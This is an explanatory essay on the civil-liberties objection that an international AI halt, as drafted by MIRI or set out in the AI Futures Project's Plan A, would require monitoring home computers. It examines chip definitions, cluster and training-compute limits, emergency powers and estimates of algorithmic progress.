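# Would an AI halt mean monitoring personal computers? The civil-liberties objection and the replies

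## The proposed halt and the objection to it

Some AI researchers want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they expect that people could not control it and might not survive it. In this debate, a halt means an internationally agreed and enforced stop to AI development that could lead to superintelligence. The best-known proposals would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI. Critics answer that the limit would have to fall as training comes to need less computing power, until it covered personal computers, and that a government could enforce it there only by monitoring almost everyone. On this view, a halt is illegitimate or dangerous in itself, even if the risks of AI are real.

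### Training, and the chips it needs

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behavior line by line. They start with a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run an automatic process that feeds in examples, mostly text, and shifts the weights a little each time to improve the model's output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and adjusting them over an enormous body of text takes a great deal of computing power. Using the finished model to answer a question, which is called inference, takes a tiny fraction as much. More computation in training has so far produced more capable models fairly reliably, so developers have kept buying chips.

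The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

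An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI. The usual example is the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that the American company NVIDIA designed for data centers. It costs about $40,000, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one would take about thirty years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers therefore link thousands of chips into a cluster to work on one model. Because chips differ in speed, people who draft limits count capacity in H100-equivalents, where four chips with half the speed of an H100 count as two.

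A home computer is the same kind of machine as those used to train AI. MIRI estimates that the H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales, leaves gaming GPUs out of its count but notes that some AI practitioners use them. Home machines are not used for serious training for now, partly because they are hard to pool. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, and Alexander points out that slow connections and small memories make many small chips far less useful than their combined speed suggests.

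The dispute depends on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that reduce the computation needed for a given AI capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP this year would take a third of that next year and a ninth the year after. Falling chip prices don't change the number of FLOP needed, but they let more people afford it. Alexander says the price of a given amount of computation falls 30 percent a year.

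The proposal regulates chips, despite the importance of methods, because chips are physical objects. An algorithm can be sent in an email, and MIRI considers software much harder to police than nuclear weapons. AI chips are expensive, developers need thousands of them, and nearly all of them come through a few companies. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Most of the finished chips end up in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with a leading advocate of chip tracking, write that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare to one another. Advocates have an interest in a high figure, but critics of the halt have little need to dispute it, because their argument concerns a future in which this concentration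 no longer matters.

### A ceiling that moves downward

The idea of a falling limit on training compute goes back at least to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that TIME published on March 29, 2023. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and had by then spent twenty years working on the dangers of superintelligence. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He declined to sign it because he thought six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that governments should put a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI and "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms." He also called for tracking all GPUs sold.

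Yudkowsky's magazine article already contains the later objection in outline. He proposed lowering the ceiling over time but didn't say where it should stop. He didn't mention personal computers, but gaming machines contain GPUs too, so tracking literally every GPU sold would produce a list of a great many private homes. The article gave no figure for the ceiling and didn't explain how it would be enforced on small machines, so it is good evidence of where the idea came from but not of what halt advocates would now put in a treaty.

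At the time, people argued less about surveillance than about Yudkowsky's statement that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center, which the trade publication Data Center Dynamics put in its headline. In notes he added over the next two days, he answered the charge that he had called for violence. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about what a halt could require so that honest opponents could say it was too much. People who raise the surveillance objection do say that, but about a requirement he had not listed.

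### MIRI's draft and Plan A

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, believes that AI built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone once it became superintelligent. Its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty for a halt in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitors training above 10²² FLOP, and keeps every linked set of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. The halt could last for decades.

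Scher and colleagues argue that if the computation needed for a given capability drops threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch drops at the same rate, and consumer computers eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they add that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so." They propose restricting research so that the computation needed for training stops falling.

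This is a real change from 2023, when Yudkowsky assumed that algorithms would keep improving and proposed lowering the ceiling on computing power to compensate. His colleagues at MIRI would instead ban the research that improves them. Their proposal still allows the ceiling to fall, since an international technical body could revise the thresholds. MIRI and its critics both say that home computers shouldn't be monitored. They disagree about whether a halt could avoid such monitoring indefinitely, and about whether a ban on research is much better than surveillance.

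The other plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, foresaw a race to superintelligence that ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read that scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported on its sequel. The sequel, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026 and sets out Plan A. Its six authors, who include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommend the plan but do not claim that it will happen. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when the authors would otherwise expect it.

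Under Plan A, companies would keep training AI rather than halt, but in data centers that both sides could inspect. The two governments would raise the permitted level of capability together, with a long pause around the level of the best human experts. The authors also describe a full shutdown, Plan S, and one of them conceded in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that it might be the better plan.

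Even so, Plan A became the main target of the surveillance objection that summer. Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan and so is not neutral, counted the objection among the most common and quoted "Orwellian dystopia" and "global panopticon" as typical phrases. The deal works only if each government knows where the other's AI chips are, and many readers feared that a worldwide register of chips would lead to something worse. Alexander thinks such phrases exaggerate what is paperwork for chip factories. Yet in *Introducing Plan A*, another post on the same blog, he grants much of what the critics say about the longer run. Training that now needs a city-sized data center may later need only the kind of hardware a university owns. A deal between governments that don't trust each other would then be impossible, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. Preventing that entirely, he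 writes, "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions."

Plan A would rather finish before that point than try to hold it off. The objection is therefore stronger against MIRI's proposed halt, which has no end date and leaves many more years for training to get cheaper.

### Four premises

Set out in order, the objection runs like this:

1. Training gets cheaper: better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for an AI of given capability, and better chips reduce the price of that computation.
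2. A limit meant to keep dangerous AI out of reach must therefore fall too, until it reaches the endpoint, where ordinary personal computers are enough.
3. Nobody can enforce a limit on personal computers without pervasive monitoring of the people who own them.
4. Such monitoring is illegitimate or dangerous.

The argument concludes that a halt that keeps working would also be illegitimate or dangerous. This assumes that the halt lasts long enough for the limit to fall to the level of personal computers, which might not happen in five years. MIRI, however, talks of a halt lasting decades, which would satisfy the assumption.

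Researchers can test the claim that training needs less computation over time by comparing how much it took to reach the same test score in different years, and they can project the trend forward. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI would take, as Scher and colleagues admit when they explain their choice of thresholds, so the projection has no known endpoint. The trend also comes from years of open research and fast-growing clusters. A halt would interfere with both, so the projection describes what would happen if the halt did nothing to slow research, and MIRI intends the halt to slow it.

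Whether the limit must then keep falling as long as the cost does depends partly on treaty texts. A draft shows who may lower a limit, by what procedure, and what its drafters would try first. It is weaker evidence of what a frightened government would do in the twentieth year of an agreement.

Judging enforcement on personal computers requires technical evidence about what a chip, an operating system or an internet provider could detect, and how easily an owner could get round it. The record of earlier attempts to control what people keep and do at home is also relevant, since a method that works in a laboratory may need informers and house searches in practice. Critics usually assume that enforcement would require monitoring, but a manufacturer could build chips that block AI training, and then nobody would have to be watched. Alexander expects something of the kind if consumer hardware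 ever becomes a danger. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, who owns a powerful home workstation built from old server parts, replied that this was exactly the thing to fear. The reader objected both to registering the machine and to any built-in control over what it may do. That objection applies even without spying, because it concerns who controls a machine that its owner has paid for.

All four premises concern training. If someone had already trained a dangerous model and its files were circulating, governments would have to control who runs it. Scher and colleagues concede that this would take more invasive measures, and they cite it as a reason to stop before such a model exists.

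The last premise combines two claims that need different support. The first is that pervasive monitoring of private computers is wrong in itself, even if honest officials run it and never misuse what they learn. A long record of good behavior by agencies would therefore not refute it. Constitutional and human-rights law is relevant, but courts settle what is lawful, and a person may reasonably think a lawful search unjust. The second claim is a prediction that powers created for a halt would spread to other uses and might end in a tyranny that nobody could undo. History can count for or against this prediction. So can a comparison with the alternative, and MIRI makes one when it replies that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries the greater risk of dictatorship. Someone who holds that the monitoring is wrong in itself can accept this reply and still object, unless they also think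 that rights give way when the danger is great enough.

Alexander separates the direct harm of a regulation from the growth of state power that comes with enforcing it. A cocaine ban, for example, deprives people who enjoy the drug, and enforcing it has also brought no-knock raids and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. He treats the fear of a surveillance state as a concern about state power. That fits the prediction of tyranny reasonably well, but a person whose computer the state inspects would surely call the inspection itself a direct harm.

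How much weight either claim should get depends on how likely superintelligence is, a question outside the four premises. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who favors taking such plans seriously, collected responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) and noticed that people who equate any control over computing power with dictatorship are mostly the same people who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. This is one partisan's impression and isn't based on a count. If he is right, some of the disagreement over liberty is actually about forecasts, and evidence about surveillance won't settle that part.

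## What the published plans would monitor

Neither MIRI's draft treaty nor Plan A would require monitoring of home computers when it took effect. Both contain rules that could later apply to private owners, and some of MIRI's, read literally, already do. MIRI has published its rules clause by clause with a commentary, so readers can check how they would apply to someone who owns a few graphics cards.

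Under the draft, each country that joins promises to stop everyone on its territory from crossing the limits, which would apply to private individuals through national law. An international technical body, overseen by a council initially made up of the United States and China, would maintain the definitions and coordinate inspections.

### The definition of an AI chip

Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations." Their examples are GPUs, TPUs (Google's AI processors) and NPUs, the small AI processors built into many new laptops and phones. The definition can also include hardware designed for other purposes if it can be effectively repurposed for AI. Read literally, it covers gaming cards and a large share of new laptops. They note that the term would have to be defined more precisely in an annex, which they left for later.

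The definition is broad partly by design. The drafters see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so they would monitor a set of chips if someone could configure it for AI and its total capacity exceeds a limit. A broad definition does consumers little harm if every rule has such a limit, but some don't. One clause forbids any sale or transfer of AI chips unless the technical body authorizes and tracks it, although it presumes approval for sales among member countries. Another requires governments to give fourteen days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad. If these clauses applied to every chip in the definition, a government would have to notify an international body before someone sold a used gaming card to a neighbor.

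The drafters evidently don't intend to cover gaming cards. Under their commentary, authorities would monitor only sales above one H100-equivalent. The commentary also describes today's AI chips as easy to distinguish from smartphone chips, partly by their large high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that current gaming cards lack. Gaming cards would be excluded if the annex defined AI chips by this memory, but included if it covered any hardware that people could repurpose for AI. Critics can fairly complain that nobody has written the annex, which would draw the line that matters most to consumers.

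The agreement would affect ordinary electronics in countries that stayed outside it from the start. Members could sell advanced chips of any kind there only with the technical body's authorization and tracking. "Advanced" here means made with a 28-nanometer or newer process, which includes the main processor in practically every current phone and laptop.

### Limits on clusters and on training runs

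The central rule would keep linked sets of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which the draft calls covered clusters, in declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues note that very few individuals own that many and that nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old game consoles. They also have a practical reason for not setting the limit lower, which is that inspectors can easily find a data center with 100,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

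Chips count as linked if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work on a task together. The drafters chose 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that, so a home connection alone would not trigger the rule. But the other two tests have no minimum speed. MIRI estimates that the best consumer hardware has about a third of an H100's capacity, so roughly fifty top gaming cards would exceed the limit. If gaming cards count as AI chips, the rule would cover an esports arena with fifty good machines, and also fifty strangers who lend their cards to a volunteer training project over the internet. The draft would require all those cards to be in a declared facility, which would effectively ban the volunteer project.

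Separate limits apply to the amount of computation in a training run, wherever the run takes place:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight or approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government must report the run in advance and give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods from an approved list.
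- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.
- For further training of a model that already exists, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same numbers but a lighter procedure for the middle band. If the international agency does not respond within thirty days, its silence counts as approval. The later version requires two signatures instead.

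### A gamer, a hobbyist and a university lab

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic pace, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table uses the same arithmetic for other owners and counts a top gaming card as a third of an H100. That is generous, because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5080 has 16.

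| Owner | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer with one top card | 0.33 | 1 year | 10 years | 96 years |
| Hobbyist with four top cards | 1.33 | 3 months | 2.4 years | 24 years |
| University lab with 20 H100s | 20 | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |

The gamer would have to do almost nothing to comply. One card is far below the cluster limit, and a training run on it would need approval only after a year of running day and night. The commentary also wouldn't have authorities pay attention to the sale of a single card. The technical body would have to lower the cluster limit almost fiftyfold for it to cover this machine.

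The hobbyist's position is less clear. The article on chips requires governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of AI chips, so that they notice new covered clusters. It sets no lower bound, and the figure of one H100-equivalent appears only in the commentary. A customer who buys four gaming cards at once would go unnoticed if officials apply that figure to each chip, but not if they apply it to the whole order. The drafters considered requiring formal registration of every chip and sale above one H100-equivalent, but decided it was unnecessary. They expected few such chips to be unaccounted for once governments had cataloged the clusters, and they thought whistleblowers would help to expose new ones. This reasoning would no longer hold if many unaccounted-for chips did turn up.

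A hobbyist who trained a model on four cards for more than three months would pass 10²² FLOP. The duty to report applies to the run, however small the machine. The government would have to report it to the technical body, and two foreign-policy rivals would have to send inspectors to the hobbyist's home, which in practice amounts to a prohibition. The draft also presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorization and in breach of the training limits is trying to create superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that hobbyists wouldn't cross the threshold accidentally while training small, permitted models, and the table supports this. Most people who work on AI at home adjust existing models, which takes far less computation.

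*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has no routine way of finding out about the hobbyist's run. Its continuous on-site checks apply to declared clusters. For everything else it relies on informants and on member countries' intelligence services, which may use methods including cyber and signals intelligence. International inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only twenty times a year in any one country. That cap would prevent them from inspecting homes on a large scale, though it doesn't bind national police, and a majority of the council could change it.

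The university lab falls under the rules because its 20 H100s are in one building and exceed the limit by four. Within 120 days the government would have to enter them in a register, with serial numbers and details of how they connect, and update the register at least every 90 days. The lab might keep the chips where they are, or it might have to send them to a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, though it would still own them. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, ask what each job was for and rerun some jobs to check the answers. They could also require chips with a remote off switch. If they could not verify what the chips were doing, the lab would have to power them down. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

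The lab also could not simply sell four of its chips or move half of them to another campus, because governments promise not to let owners split up a cluster to escape the rules. This is a heavy burden for a group that might be studying proteins, but it is similar to how safety officers already manage a laboratory's radioactive material, and it involves nobody's private computer. The civil-liberties objection is persuasive mostly because of what would happen if governments extended the lab's rules to hobbyists.

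### The dispute over "eight GPUs"

Public argument about the cluster limit began with a lower number. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggested that international monitoring might begin above eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Those are data-center chips, and eight of them cost as much as a house, but most people know a GPU as a part in a gaming PC. In online discussions of the book, one defender complained of a straw man and expected the misunderstanding to be common, while another participant blamed the wording for making people think of consumer hardware.

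To reassure readers, the book's online appendix described an H100 as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than consumer CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The participant who had criticized the wording objected that this was the wrong comparison, because the rule would affect people with gaming GPUs first, and the H100's advantage over a gaming GPU is nowhere near a thousandfold.

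A contributor who had helped to write the appendix and the draft treaty conceded much of this. An H100 is probably less than ten times as powerful as the best consumer GPUs, the contributor wrote. NVIDIA also sells desktop cards for AI that often come within a factor of three of its data-center chips, and the contributor expected the treaty to classify these as AI chips and so control them. The contributor still defended the comparison with ordinary computers because it bears on how burdensome the treaty would be. In the contributor's view, having to ban top consumer GPUs would be "not so bad," but banning laptops would be very burdensome or impossible.

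This is one person's comment in a discussion thread, and the contributor described these opinions as weak and left the definition to the future technical body. It still shows that someone close to the drafting expected the rules to cover hardware that individuals buy and keep on a desk, which the appendix had obscured. The draft lets anyone keep chips at home below the cluster limit, so control need not mean confiscation, but it would mean tracking sales, and possibly more if the limits fell. The contributor drew the line between high-end cards and laptops on grounds of cost. A critic who thinks the state has no business with a person's own machine would want a firmer reason.

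The drafters later settled on 16 H100-equivalents, which a note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes as twice the figure given in the book as clearly safe, and "likely still safe for some time yet." Scher and colleagues also write that the limit might have to come back down, to 8 for example. At 8, the hobbyist with four gaming cards would still be well below the limit, though about 25 such cards in one place would make a covered cluster.

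### The power to lower the limits

If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, could immediately change the training limits, the size at which a cluster is covered and the boundaries of the research that the agreement restricts. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could block that approval. The council would appoint the Director-General for four years and could dismiss them at any time.

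*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same thirty-day power but a different council, with fifteen members. If they failed to reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting could make the change permanent. Other countries could therefore have outvoted the United States on how many chips an American may keep at home. Under the newer version, a lasting cut to that number would need the US government's consent, but citizens of most other member countries would have no representative with a vote.

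Once both powers have approved a lower limit, either can also veto raising it again, so a cut they made in a panic could outlast the panic. The draft contains no rule against reissuing a thirty-day emergency order when it expires, although Washington or Beijing could veto it each time.

None of the clauses on training, clusters or revision sets a minimum threshold. Under them, the council could lower the cluster limit to one H100-equivalent, which four top gaming cards exceed, or to a level that a single card exceeds. The technical body may also propose changes to the definitions, and a wider definition of an AI chip could bring in consumer hardware even if the numbers stayed the same. MIRI could have written in a minimum, such as a promise that the agreement will never cover a single consumer device. That would have given the drafters somewhat less flexibility if training came to need so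 little compute that home machines could do it, which is the case their critics worry about.

### Plan A's rules for chips and consumers

Plan A would regulate the supply of AI chips and would have no rules for individual computer users at the start. Scott Alexander lists the main requirements on Astral Codex Ten. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centers that house them would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centers would need strong defenses against hackers, and those that trained AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. They would also have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, the chips would carry cryptographic controls that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Until those controls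 were ready, the plan would rely on cruder off switches.

Under Plan A, the two governments would use the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC to find existing chips. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the plan, estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of them, as Alexander reports in his introduction to the plan on Astral Codex Ten. The chips would then move to licensed data centers, where each side could send auditors. Alexander mentions no exemption for small holdings, so a person who owned a couple of H100s might have to give them up, whereas MIRI's draft would let them keep the chips at home.

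People would not need a licence for a laptop or a phone. Alexander's rule of thumb is that a device that costs less than an H100 doesn't contain one. That is true, but NVIDIA's desktop AI cards cost far less than an H100, and whether their owners would have to register depends on where a law set the threshold.

The plan leaves consumer hardware alone because pooling it to train AI works badly. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and even that used AI chips. The plan estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could gather in secret. This estimate depends on current methods. A technique that cut the necessary computation tenfold would also cut the required share of devices tenfold.

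The plan does address the risk of a boom in production. If factories were on course to make about twice as much consumer hardware as they do now, one group might acquire enough of it without attracting attention. Governments could then use either or both of two remedies. One is a cap-and-trade system, in which a government would limit the total consumer computing power that manufacturers may sell and let them trade permits. This would raise prices much as a tax would. The other is to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Manufacturers could sell as many redesigned chips as they liked.

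Neither remedy would require a list of who owns which laptop. A cap applies to manufacturers, and a redesigned chip works without sending information to anyone. Alexander concludes that the plan would take the chip industry from about average to more strictly regulated than roughly 95% of US industries, temporarily tax consumer hardware, and ban the training of new open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). He calls these substantial losses of freedom but denies that any of them amounts to surveillance. He has a good case that the regulation and the tax do not, though a redesigned chip would still restrict its owner.

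He also suggests that governments might be able to skip the consumer rules if AI does not cause an explosion of economic growth. But he calculates that even at current growth rates, consumer computing power would reach twice today's level in the mid-2030s, several years before the plan ends. And in the plan's own scenario, growth does explode, reaching annual rates in the double and even triple digits once AI can do most office work. If events followed this hoped-for scenario, the consumer rules would probably take effect.

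Two other parts of Plan A affect privacy but have little to do with chips. The plan calls for zero data retention in consumer AI services, meaning that companies would not store what people type to a chatbot or what it answers. This would reduce existing monitoring of users. The United States, China and their partners would also confine AI-assisted industry to special economic zones that all of them would monitor heavily, because fast growth could produce weapons as well as cures. Alexander mentions this rule only briefly, but it would extend monitoring from computers to factories and laboratories, and it could affect more people than a register of chips would.

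### What a text leaves open

Both plans are proposals by private organizations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its writers are not policymakers and that readers should treat its numbers as guesses. Negotiators might raise the limits, add a floor or drop the emergency power. If they kept that power, the treaty's wording would reveal little about how officials would use it.

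There are reasons to expect restraint in lowering the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because smaller clusters are so hard to find, and each further reduction would make enforcement harder. The American and Chinese governments would both have to justify a lasting reduction to their own companies and hobbyists. MIRI also hopes that its restrictions on research would make reductions unnecessary by keeping training from getting cheaper.

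But the drafters recommend erring toward low limits, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI would take and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. A Director-General who shared that view would have little reason to wait for proof. Suppose someone trained an alarming model with 10²¹ FLOP, which the hobbyist's four cards could perform in about nine days. The Director-General could lower the monitoring threshold below that figure the same day. The draft does not specify how governments would then enforce the new threshold on home computers.

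## How soon a training limit could reach personal computers

Officials would need a way to enforce a limit on home computers only if training came to take so little computation that those computers could do it. Scher and colleagues expect this if present trends continue, but they give no date. A rough date follows from the speed of a home computer and the rate at which the computation needed for a given capability falls. Engineers know the speed fairly well, but published estimates of the fall range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year.

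### The threefold estimate

MIRI takes its threefold figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result recorded how well a model predicted the next word in a standard collection of text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. Earlier research had found that the prediction error falls in a regular way as models get bigger and train on more text:

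error = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Ho and colleagues added a yearly growth rate, estimated from the data, to both N and D, so that one weight in a 2022 model could be as effective as several in a 2015 model. In their preferred version, the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. MIRI rounds the central estimate to three.

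They also estimated the gain from a single invention, the transformer, which was invented in 2017 and has been the network design behind nearly all language models since. It matched older designs with 7.2 times less computation, though the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7. Scher and colleagues treat this as a warning because it amounts to about two years of average progress arriving at once. Governments could watch a smooth trend gradually weaken their limit, but they might get little notice of a jump.

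The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They say they have no compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones. Someone training a model on a home computer would have to do something close to that, because the computer's memory limits the model's size.

### Higher estimates

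Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. Its main method gave a sixfold fall per year, and other ways of handling the data gave tenfold and twentyfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses the sixfold figure, but takes it from the same team, so it adds no separate evidence. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher who led the threefold estimate reviews the literature and now guesses about tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

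The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, published a month after the treaty. For each of several levels of ability, Scher measured how fast the least computation any model had needed to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgment of each level was 60-fold. Scher expected a decline of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later MIRI paper, gives the range of estimates as 3-fold to 60-fold.

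Records of this kind depend on very few models, so trends drawn from them can be absurd. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out in 2025, about a month after Grok 4, and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair would mean the computation needed falls fivefold every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

A bigger difficulty with applying these figures to a halt is that they measure catching up, meaning how little computation developers need to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an earlier model's abilities for about 3 percent of its training computation. The small model does not surpass the large one. If a halt worked, hobbyists would have no dangerous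 model to copy, and the catch-up rate would overstate how fast a training limit would approach personal computers. Home users could still copy whatever models already existed when the halt began. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this distinction, attributing most advances at the frontier to larger training runs and finding the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier.

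### Slower progress in small training runs

Controlled experiments give lower estimates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions made since 2012. At the smallest scales, all the inventions together cut the computation needed by a factor of less than 100, compared with the 22,000 that the trend implies. Much of the difference seems to come from inventions that help more as training runs get bigger. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the older design to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated such curves to training runs of the size common in 2023, they estimated a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools four estimates, describes this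 one as much lower than the others.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, worked at a scale that a hobbyist could reach. They trained models with a published recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a top gaming card could perform in about eight hours. The computation needed for a given test score fell only 1.57-fold a year. Over the six years, better text cut the computation needed twelvefold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han think they missed gains that appear only in larger runs. They also point out that most of the better text came from filtering the same copy of the web, which nobody can keep doing forever.

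These experiments make it more plausible that a training limit would be slow to reach personal computers, but a home computer can go beyond small-scale training if it runs for long enough. A top gaming card performs about 10²² FLOP in a year, close to the size of the 2023 runs for which Gundlach and colleagues project large gains. Their projection is also shaky, because it extends five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which Epoch AI notes stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP.

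If Gundlach and colleagues are right, though, limiting the size of training runs would itself slow algorithmic progress, because developers would neither benefit from inventions that need scale nor discover new ones. They list regulation as one possible cause of such a slowdown.

The agreement among estimates of around threefold a year is weaker support than it first appears. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three: the halving every eight months, a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a threefold rate that researchers derived from prices after allowing for cheaper hardware. Only the eight-month figure measures training computation.

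### From a yearly rate to a date

On MIRI's reasoning, the draft's cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents has to shrink in step with the computation needed for a given capability. If that falls by a factor of g each year, the limit after t years is 16 / gᵗ, and it reaches a home machine with a capacity of c H100-equivalents after

years = ln(16/c) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. MIRI's comparison of the H100 with consumer PCs puts c between 1/3 and 1/10. For a top gaming card, at 1/3, the limit has to fall 48-fold. That takes about 3.5 years if the computation needed falls threefold a year, 5.6 years if it halves, and 21 years if g is only 1.2, as it might be if research slowed sharply or governments restricted it.

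Home machines also get faster, which brings the date closer. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, cites a 30 percent yearly fall in the price of computation. If home buyers got all of that fall, the same money would buy 1.43 times as much computation each year as the year before, which would add ln(1.43) to the formula's denominator. The last two columns of the table include this term.

| Yearly fall in computation needed (g) | Top gaming card, c = 1/3 | Weaker PC, c = 1/10 | Top gaming card, chips improving | Weaker PC, chips improving |
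|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 4.6 years | 2.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 5.6 years | 7.3 years | 3.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.2 | 21 years | 28 years | 7 years | 9 years |

Faster chips make a large difference only when algorithms improve slowly. With no algorithmic progress, chips alone would bring the limit down to a top gaming card in about eleven years. Chips may improve more slowly than this assumes. Alexander's mid-2030s date for a doubling of the world's consumer computing power implies growth of roughly 8 percent a year. If individual machines improved at that pace, the 21 years would shrink to 15 instead of 7. Total computing power depends on how many devices people buy as well as on how fast each one is, so neither figure is quite the right input for the formula.

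A discovery as large as the transformer would bring every date forward, by 1.8 years at the threefold rate and by about 11 years at the slowest rate in the table. The date would be later for slower machines. A contributor to MIRI's draft guessed that an H100 is between 3 and 300 times better at AI tasks than most consumer laptops, and at the threefold rate the limit would take 7.7 years to reach the weakest of those. The smaller memory of home machines, which c ignores, would delay it further.

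### Why the date could be later

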